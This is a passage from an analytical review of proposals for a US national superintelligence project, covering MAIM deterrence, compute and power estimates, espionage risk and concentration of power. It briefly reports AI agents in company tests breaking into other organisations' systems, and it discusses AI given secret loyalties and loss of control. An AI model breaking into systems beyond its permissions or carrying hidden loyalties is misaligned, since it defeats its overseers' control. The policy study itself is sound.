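He worries about both missing a real bid for superintelligence and attacking a project that was never one. False alarms could make the second mistake common. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 large computing projects are real bids, and that an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of the harmless projects. It would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms would be false.

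Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and other critics the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. (Both essays appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.) They accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but a government considering a national project would still face the danger of a mistaken attack.

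A national project would change how much rivals could see. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some at several sites. Merging them would give foreign spies fewer places to watch, and a public budget would reveal the project's aim. But the state would also bring military secrecy. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat of sabotage works only if security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. A national project secure enough to keep foreign intelligence services out would prevent rivals from seeing its progress, which might frighten them more.

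On whether rivals could damage a project, Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The original paper estimates that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

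*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND response published within days of the paper's release, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies strongly to a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. It applies less to corrupting one training run, and less still to attacking a national project that has put most of its computers in a few places, since centralisation would make the American effort easier to cripple than it is now.

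### Deciding when the project has gone too far

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to draw a line at "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. Researchers using AI tools, as they do today, would not count. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, and that if those projections are wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

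They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. The comparison is loose because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion would happen inside a data centre, and developers would approach it gradually as they handed more of their work to AI. Hendrycks has been vague about lesser triggers. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or in making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, he answered that it would depend.

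In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still have to be tested and products manufactured, so many of the advantages would take years to become usable power. If he is right, rivals will have less reason to attack, because no one step will threaten them with subjugation. But he concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a single sharp threshold would change his analysis. A government that announced a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI would signal to its rivals that it believed in such a threshold, whether or not one existed.

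### Whether a conflict would stay limited

Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would become nearly paranoid about the other and ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. They also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A government that defies the threat and is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives up its programme, so it may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the strategy can be useful even if it does not stop such a state. Small acts of sabotage would signal growing alarm and steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, while the cost of protecting its data centres would slow it down. A rival that pressed on would reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one, which was that fear of a crippling response would keep any power from trying for a monopoly. It also assumes that the rival would see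 each act as a warning. A government that believed it was weeks from superintelligence might instead see the sabotage as the start of a war and hurry to finish.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. They do not rule out war, however. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic disadvantage, and clear evidence of runaway AI progress might push leaders to take that risk again. A race would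 also sharpen the dispute over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Some of this criticism therefore weakens the case against a national project. If a deliberate strike is as implausible as the RAND analysts say, Washington could build superintelligence with less fear of attack than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The remaining risks would be hacking, a misjudged warning, and a crisis elsewhere that one side enters believing its time is running out.

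Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, a strategy almost opposite to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each kept pace in development and protected its computers by dispersing, hiding and hardening them. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, and that a doctrine of early sabotage reverses that logic. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritises resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say a rival could interpret hidden and hardened computers as a bid for dominance. Whether hardening calms or alarms a rival depends largely on how suddenly each side expects superintelligence to arrive.

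### A secure lead first, an agreement later

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays make the best-known case for getting ahead before negotiating. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would give the United States room for manoeuvre, because it could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The United States could then negotiate from a position of strength and oversee an international safety regime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a reason why a small lead might be enough. He wrote that because AI can help make better AI, a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

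Others give reasons for building a lead first without promising an agreement afterwards. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in both AI models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. By that reasoning, an early agreement would help China. But NIPP also holds that AI is a general-purpose technology, unsuited to arms control that counts and caps weapons. If so, a later agreement would be no easier to verify than an early one, and even with a lead, Washington would have no enforceable agreement to negotiate.

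How long would the lead have to be? Aschenbrenner's phrase sets no figure, but his plan implies a minimum. If L is the lead, S is the time the leader gives up for safety work, and T is the time it needs to turn superintelligence into power that a rival cannot resist, then the plan works only if

L > S + T

because the rival keeps moving in the meantime. With a lead of six months, four months of extra safety work leave two months in which to gain a decisive position and settle terms. Theft could end the lead at once, whatever its length, if the rival copied the model weights.

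Supporters can reply that two months would be enough during an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that rate, two months would yield 20 months of ordinary progress. The argument is most convincing for hacking, where a discovery can be used almost immediately. Missile defences and drone fleets need factories, and if Mazarr is right about how long such things take, T alone is several years.

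Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models do not support a lead of that length. In April 2025 the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged that the United States and China were probably only months apart. The USCC cited a five-year gap in chipmaking, but DeepSeek's success with modest resources suggests that a lead in chips does not produce an equally long lead in models. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the gap may be months but say that a country that automated AI research first could still leap far ahead. A lead of months might therefore be long enough to dominate a rival but too short to spend on safety. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question.

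A lead gives Washington bargaining power only if Beijing believes the finished system could overwhelm China, but that belief also gives Beijing a reason to attack before the system is finished. A longer lead would not remove this problem. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, an American lead would be less provocative but also less useful for dictating terms.

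Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner on the same point. They write that he seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could lead to dictatorship at home, and that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. Their criticism of the administration would no longer apply if policy changed, but the assumption about China would be a problem for a project under any president.

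### The "triple risk"

In an October 2026 paper, the international-relations scholar Matthew Rendall and two co-authors argue that racing to build advanced AI exposes the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI altogether. They offer no new data, but they bring the problem of control into a debate in which international-relations scholars have mostly focused on weapons and the balance of power.

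They also argue that a race could lead to war in ways other than a preventive strike. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. States that believed they were falling behind might let AI help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a decision the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated. AI capability is also harder to measure than an arsenal of planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win.

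On control, they expect a race to reward carelessness, as the game theorists do, and also to divert effort from alignment and encourage secrecy. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any project can cause a catastrophe, the least cautious one determines the risk for everyone. A national project could restrain reckless developers in its own country, but not those abroad.

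Much depends on Rendall and colleagues' claim that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They cite the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials' public statements. This is reasonable evidence about the present, but a government trying to avoid sabotage would behave in much the same way, and Arnold expects both lagging and leading states to understate their progress for that reason. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has been inconsistent too, loosening its controls on advanced chips. Their main fear is that talk of a race could start one, and an openly declared American project would signal a race far more strongly than talk does.

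Some analysts are cautious about international control. States might refuse the monitoring needed to verify a moratorium, and better algorithms could eventually let someone build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An international agency or a single multinational project would face some of the obstacles that defeated plans for the international control of atomic energy. These analysts are more hopeful about joint safety research and about bringing Chinese experts into existing forums. Even without an agreement, they say, a state has reason to share what it learns about alignment, because it does not want its rivals to lose control of their AI systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is encouraging but imperfect, since a method that makes an AI system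 follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

### What an agreement would have to supply

A national project could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals knew which activities it had ruled out. Fully autonomous AI research is the natural activity to prohibit, but inspectors would need a limit they could observe, set far enough short of the danger to leave time for a response. States could, for instance, limit the compute that any project devotes to AI-run research and require joint approval for more. NIPP's objection to counting and capping applies here to some extent, because a limit on chips would not account for better algorithms. The parties would have to revise the limit as methods improved.

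Rivals would also need warning of large training runs before their spies discovered them, and a way to verify what they were told. In the earlier illustration, inspections that cut the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from one in three to about five in six. Inspections could also ease the conflict between security and visibility, since a project can keep thieves out while letting agreed inspectors in. The incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 gives states a way to explain an accident, but reporting accidents is a much smaller commitment than declaring a training run in advance.

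Reassurance is harder to provide. Mazarr would begin with mutual promises not to attack, though he doubts that promises alone would be enough between countries with so little trust. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A project would have to give up some of its freedom to exploit a lead, perhaps by accepting an off-switch that its rivals could also use. It would have to do this before it came close to superintelligence, which reverses Aschenbrenner's order of events. Reassuring China alone would not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja single out Russia, with its weak domestic AI industry, as a country that might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

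## Estimates of how much a national project would speed up AI

How soon a rival would have reason to fear an American project depends partly on how much faster the project could move than private companies. The most detailed public estimate is in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Berg and Ho imagine the US government combining the country's private AI computing into one project and spending the same share of GDP on it as the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. They calculate that this project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run they knew of in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. They assume that the project would have money and political support, and they neither recommend nor predict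 it.

### From a share of GDP to a training run

Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. They use the larger sum, which is generous because it includes all of NASA's spending at the time. The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that Apollo alone peaked at 0.4 per cent, the same as the Manhattan Project. Using that budget would halve the result below.

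They then calculate how much computing power the money would buy, after setting aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware. In 2025 a dollar bought chips capable of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, or about $45,000 for an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI hardware. The computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 per cent a year, so three years of purchases at the same annual budget buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, times as much as the first year alone. The resulting machine would be equivalent to about 17 million H100s.

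The project would run this machine for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume that they reach 40 per cent of their top speed. They also assume a less precise number format that lets the chips work twice as fast. Multiplying everything gives

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The multiplication is right, but Berg and Ho then call the result about 10,000 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when it is about 5,700 times. The 10,000 figure fits only their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

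Their other calculation, which uses Nvidia's sales and leaves out the government's budget, supports the headline better. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and project purchases of about $230 billion a year, which together would supply the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say running those chips for 100 days would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. At that speed, and with the same 40 per cent utilisation and faster number format as before, the 27 million chips would yield 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

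Three annual budgets starting in July 2025 would last until mid-2028, but a 100-day training run ending in December 2027 would have to begin that September, early in the third budget year. Two years of spending would give only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho also say the project would be around two years ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3's release in February 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between the end of 2028 and the summer of 2029, so the project would be 12 to 20 months ahead.

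### The electricity constraint

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. They note that companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027. Alternatively, the government could expand a site such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. They conclude that the project would run short of chips before it ran short of power.

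Their 7.4 GW is probably less than half of what the project would need. They reduce the power in line with the 40 per cent utilisation, but a chip doing 40 per cent of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its full power. Dean expects each H100-equivalent to need between 550 and 700 watts in 2026 and 2027, including data-centre overheads, or 15 to 19 GW for 27 million. A later count, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), is that 15 million need more than 10 GW, and at that rate 27 million would need about 18 GW.

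At 18 GW, the new gas plants would cover only half the demand. Expanding the Abilene site would take about 9 per cent of Texas's generating capacity, and Homer City would take 28 per cent of Pennsylvania's, compared with Berg and Ho's estimates of 2 and 6 per cent. A government could still spread the run over several sites, which Berg and Ho consider easier to power than a single one. It could also afford the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion including chips, so three annual budgets of $244 billion would pay for about 18 GW.

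### Private spending has overtaken the budget

Companies have since outspent the imagined project. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the published plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. At the end of October 2026, they expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in capital during the year, up from about $640 billion in January. The new total is about 2.4 per cent of the GDP that Berg and Ho's percentages imply, or three times their Apollo-sized budget and six times their Manhattan-sized one. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. That spending alone would exceed the Apollo-sized budget.

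These sums are not directly comparable. The four companies build all over the world, and some of their planned spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter. Alphabet spent about 65 per cent of its computing infrastructure investment that quarter on servers and network equipment, and the rest on data centres. Most of the chips are used to serve cloud customers or to select advertisements and videos, rather than to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The percentage of GDP is also a loose measure because much of the investment pays for imported goods, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out.

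The comparison still favours the companies when it is limited to investment inside the United States. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) puts that investment at more than $270 billion a year for computers and another $42 billion for data centre construction. The total is about 1 per cent of GDP, although it includes ordinary office computers.

The number of chips is more informative than the amount of money. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects global compute to grow about threefold again in 2026. Five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the 2025 total, by Epoch AI's count. If they keep that share, they will own more than 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, well above the 27 million that Berg and Ho wanted to assemble by late 2027. Enough hardware for their project will therefore probably exist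 before then without public money, but many companies will be using it for different purposes.

### What public money could still buy

Another $244 billion a year would increase the four companies' spending by a third. If that bought a third more computing, a developer whose compute quadruples every year would reach any given level of compute two or three months sooner. It might buy less. Dean expects limited capacity for packaging chips and making their memory to hold back production through 2027. Microsoft recently cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. With supply this limited, a government that spent more would mostly take chips from other buyers.

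That could still matter a great deal to one developer. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a project with $244 billion could outbid it almost five to one. But this would pool compute by buying it away from others. A government could do the same more cheaply by using priority orders, such as the DX rating that the USCC recommended, to be supplied first.

Public money would make more difference if private investors pulled back. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the cash their businesses generated, according to the Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In a November survey cited in PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the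 big cloud companies to announce an investment cut within six months. After a crash, a state could keep construction going, but this would do more to maintain the current pace of AI development than to raise it.

### How much pooling would add

Without a crash, most of any speed-up would have to come from pooling chips, power and staff. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Newer data suggest a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 0.6 million at xAI. The total of 6.1 million is 3.5 times OpenAI's figure. If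 a leading developer's compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, OpenAI would reach that total by itself in 9 to 11 months, so a merger at the end of 2025 would have gained the project about that much time. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

A government willing to shut down products could gain more. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its billion or so users. If the project used all five developers' chips for research, it would have about seven times OpenAI's research compute, equal to 15 to 17 months of growth. Doing so would also cut off the customers whose payments fund much of the industry.

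The gain from pooling will shrink if the market concentrates without government help. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, expand a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80 per cent within five years. A state would then have little to add to either company.

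The speedup from combining staff is harder to estimate. Competing laboratories repeat one another's experiments and keep their best methods secret, so a merged project could save effort and combine discoveries, but nobody has estimated how much time this would save.

### Why a merged project might be slower

Critics of centralisation doubt that a merged project would use its advantages well. A laboratory's progress depends on many small decisions, such as which ideas to test, how to fix a failing training run and whom to promote. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a good one. Competition lets the best-run company pull ahead, but a single project would depend on whichever managers the government chose. Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons a merger might slow the United States down, but does not claim to know whether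 they would outweigh the extra compute.

Security requirements would also add delays. If the project required clearances, some foreign researchers could not join and others would wait months for approval. Engineers would have to combine several companies' code and data centres while lawyers disputed who owned them. Pooling would gain only 9 to 11 months, so a reorganisation that stopped work for a year would leave the project behind where the leading company would have been on its own.

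A takeover could also drive away private money. Investors finance data centres because they hope to profit from AI products, and they would have less reason to do so if the state owned the best models. An Apollo-sized budget would replace only about a third of what the four companies now spend. This is a strong objection to nationalisation but a much weaker one to contracts that leave the companies in business, though such contracts would pool fewer resources.

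The Manhattan Project did not face this difficulty, because no industry was already spending several times its budget on atomic bombs. The critics base their case on how organisations usually behave, not on measurement. Berg and Ho's calculation has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that management makes no difference.

### More compute is not proportionally more capability

A model's errors fall slowly as training compute grows, and each further improvement of the same size takes several times more compute, so even a well-run project with 3.5 times the compute would not be 3.5 times as capable. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute cut errors by a tenth, the 3.5-fold increase from pooling would cut them by about 6 per cent, and a training run with 5,700 times the compute of GPT-4's would cut them by a third. Modest reductions in error can bring large gains in useful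 ability, but nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear.

Developers also cannot use all their chips for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Dean expects training runs to use only about a fifth of a leading developer's compute in 2027. At that share, the 27 million chips would support a run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Experiments also take time, because researchers need results from smaller runs before they risk a very large one. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

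Compute could matter more than these reasons suggest if AI systems take over much of the research. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of a superintelligent system on 6 per cent of its compute. A project with several times as many chips could run several million. But Dean assumes the very rapid progress described in *AI 2027*, and extra researchers, human or artificial, would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

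### Alarm abroad and time to negotiate

Foreign governments would have to judge a merged project mostly by its chips, because its methods are much harder to observe. Based on figures for the end of 2025, they would see one organisation take control of 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had been using the day before. The country's total compute would not have changed, and the merged staff might spend their first months reorganising. The project could therefore frighten rival governments long before it outpaced the companies it replaced, and it might never outpace them.

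The extra lead might not last either. Dean expects China to keep about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute through 2027 while combining it in a national effort, and an American merger would give Beijing another reason to do so. Public money could also make a bigger difference in China. TS Lombard estimates in Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026) put Chinese spending on data centres at about 0.4 per cent of GDP and American AI investment at roughly 2 per cent. However, American export controls limit how many advanced chips that money could buy.

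If companies alone would reach a dangerous level of capability in four years, a speed-up of 9 to 11 months would leave negotiators just over three years. That is a real loss, but smaller than talk of a Manhattan Project suggests, and a rival that knew the true figure would have less reason to rush or attack. The US government could make the figure easier to believe by declaring how much compute the project had and how much of it went into training. It could also use the pooled chips for safety research and keep to the companies' pace. Negotiators would then lose no time, but China would need some way to check that the US was not using the chips for anything else.

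## Comparisons of company-led, national and multinational development

A national project that gained only a few months might still be worthwhile if it prevented model theft, gave researchers more time for safety work, or stopped American companies racing one another. It could also give a few officials enormous power. Analysts have compared regulated private companies, a single national project, and a project shared by several governments on these grounds. No government is publicly known to run its own frontier AGI programme, so the comparisons draw on interviews, analogies and reasoning about incentives.

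### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner made his 2024 case for a national project, in *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, mainly as a forecast. He expected officials in Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI-assisted hacking or the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading laboratory. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would be working at a secure site. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid-19 for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

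He thought the state might not own the laboratories. The laboratories could instead work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Private firms could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for state control. He argues that a company cannot protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, that no chief executive should command a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush through the months when the hardest safety decisions arose. He admits that the government might also handle those decisions badly, but thinks that leaving them to start-ups would be worse.

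By October 2026 no such project existed. Rival companies still ran the leading American laboratories, and private investors had supplied much of the money Aschenbrenner expected from Congress. His deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, but the period covered by another of his forecasts has. In June 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Nobody outside the intelligence services can easily judge that forecast, because a successful theft would normally stay secret.

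### Keeping model weights from foreign spies

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case that companies cannot keep out state spies. The brothers run Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

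One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. The first could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. Other interviewees worried more about people than software. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory estimated that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, many of them in China, where the authorities can put pressure on their relatives. Protecting the weights would not be enough, because some research ideas could make training ten times more efficient and take only ten minutes to explain.

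Harris and Harris also visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months.

Readers cannot check most of this evidence, because nearly all the witnesses are anonymous and many passages in the published text are blacked out. The boldest claim, that Beijing probably knows every algorithmic secret in every American laboratory, is a judgement by the two writers and the former officials they interviewed. Chinese success does not prove it, because Chinese researchers can clearly make algorithmic advances themselves. The two writers report, for example, that DeepSeek published three simple techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient.

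In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computer systems, which gave more reason to doubt the companies' security. Containing a model is a different problem from preventing espionage, but a company that cannot reliably contain its own agents may also struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A state project would be testing similar agents and could make similar mistakes, and it might not disclose them.

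Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expect that merging the laboratories into a single project would make them harder to steal from, because the project would have fewer security systems to defend and closer government support. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might try harder to break in and start sooner, before the defences were ready. They add that a very large project could have more weak points than the separate companies combined, since each extra employee or building gives attackers another way in.

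One reader replied that this last comparison was unfair because, with the same total staff and money, a merged project should be easier to defend. Its security team would have one set of software to check instead of three. Hadshar and Davidson answered that a government in a hurry would not keep the total the same, and that three laboratories with 100 employees each might become a project with 1,000.

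The number of staff matters if the main threat is disloyal employees. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign service. The chance of at least one spy is then 26 per cent among 300 people and 63 per cent among 1,000. Vetting that cut each person's chance to 3 in 10,000 would lower the larger project's risk to 26 per cent. However, a spy in one of three companies could steal only that company's secrets, while a spy in a merged project might reach everything unless its managers had divided the work into compartments.

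The same reader doubted that early attacks would do much harm, because the stolen models would still be weak. Hadshar and Davidson replied that they were not confident good security would be in place by the time models became dangerous, with or without a merger. The reader also thought better defences would deter China along with everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson thought such defences would deter China less than other thieves, because China is more skilled and a merger might give it a stronger motive to steal.

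Government ownership would leave some security weaknesses in place. Harris and Harris found that American data centres depend on Chinese-made electrical equipment, and that a single Taiwanese firm makes 70 per cent of the chips that monitor servers remotely. A government project would have to buy from the same suppliers for years, until new factories opened. Several of the measures Harris and Harris recommend do not require a national project. For example, the intelligence services could brief companies regularly on threats, and the National Security Agency could help to test their defences.

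That supports Hadshar and Davidson's view that the government could secure several companies without merging them. But it would probably have to compel them. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company had little to fear from the government over poor security, but could lose the race if it slowed down to improve it. A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove much of that disadvantage. The security argument for state involvement is therefore strong, but it supports a single project only if the state cannot or will not protect several companies.

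### Racing at home and time for safety work

Aschenbrenner expects the competitive pressure to neglect safety to be strongest during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The Western laboratories might all agree that they should use part of their lead to work on safety, but none could risk doing so alone. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow then.

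Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same advantage in a single project, which could set one standard for when to stop and apply it without pressure from a domestic rival. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but they doubt the effect would be large. Teams inside one organisation can still compete for promotion, computers and credit. Regulation could also slow the separate companies down. Competition has some benefits for safety too. Companies examine one another's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut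 corners.

Their more serious doubt is that a government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would find it politically difficult to slow down, even if pooling computers lengthened the American lead. Aschenbrenner unintentionally illustrates this problem when he imagines leaders who are considering a three-month delay because their safety tests look ambiguous, and who then learn that China has stolen the model and is hurrying ahead. A single project would allow those leaders to wait, but nothing in his plan would require them to.

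The state could get some of the same power without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several companies could continue to compete while a central body decided whether each could train a significantly more capable model. This would stop a cautious company from losing to a reckless domestic rival, provided the body could work quickly and resist lobbying. They accept that they may be too optimistic about regulation, since governments have little experience regulating catastrophic risks from AI.

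### Who would control the result

Aschenbrenner and his critics both fear that a few people could use superintelligence to seize power, but they draw opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with a private superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the American government. He would rather trust a chain of command that already controls nuclear weapons, backed by courts, elections and officers who refuse unlawful orders. These institutions have lasted for centuries, he writes, while the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories collapsed when first tested. He adds that democracies do not keep nuclear weapons in check by letting many private companies own them.

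Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. His comparison with nuclear weapons leaves this out, though the same would be true of a president. Officers can stop an unlawful order only if someone needs them to carry it out, so the tradition he relies on would weaken as AI systems replaced soldiers and officials. Harris and Harris, who share many of his views on China, also warn that a political appointee in a four-year post could end up with more power than any leader in history.

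Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways a merger would concentrate power. First, it would remove competitors, which have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Without them, it would be easier to give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Second, the public would have less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason than competing companies to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. Third, the project would be more closely integrated with the government. A president can pay closer attention to one project than to five, and the project would gain access to the state's other resources.

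These are their main reasons for tentatively opposing a merger. They also expect a merger to provoke China and to bring only modest gains in safety and security, but they list ways they could be wrong. Regulation of separate companies might fail, adequate security might require a single project, or somebody might design a project whose leaders could not abuse it.

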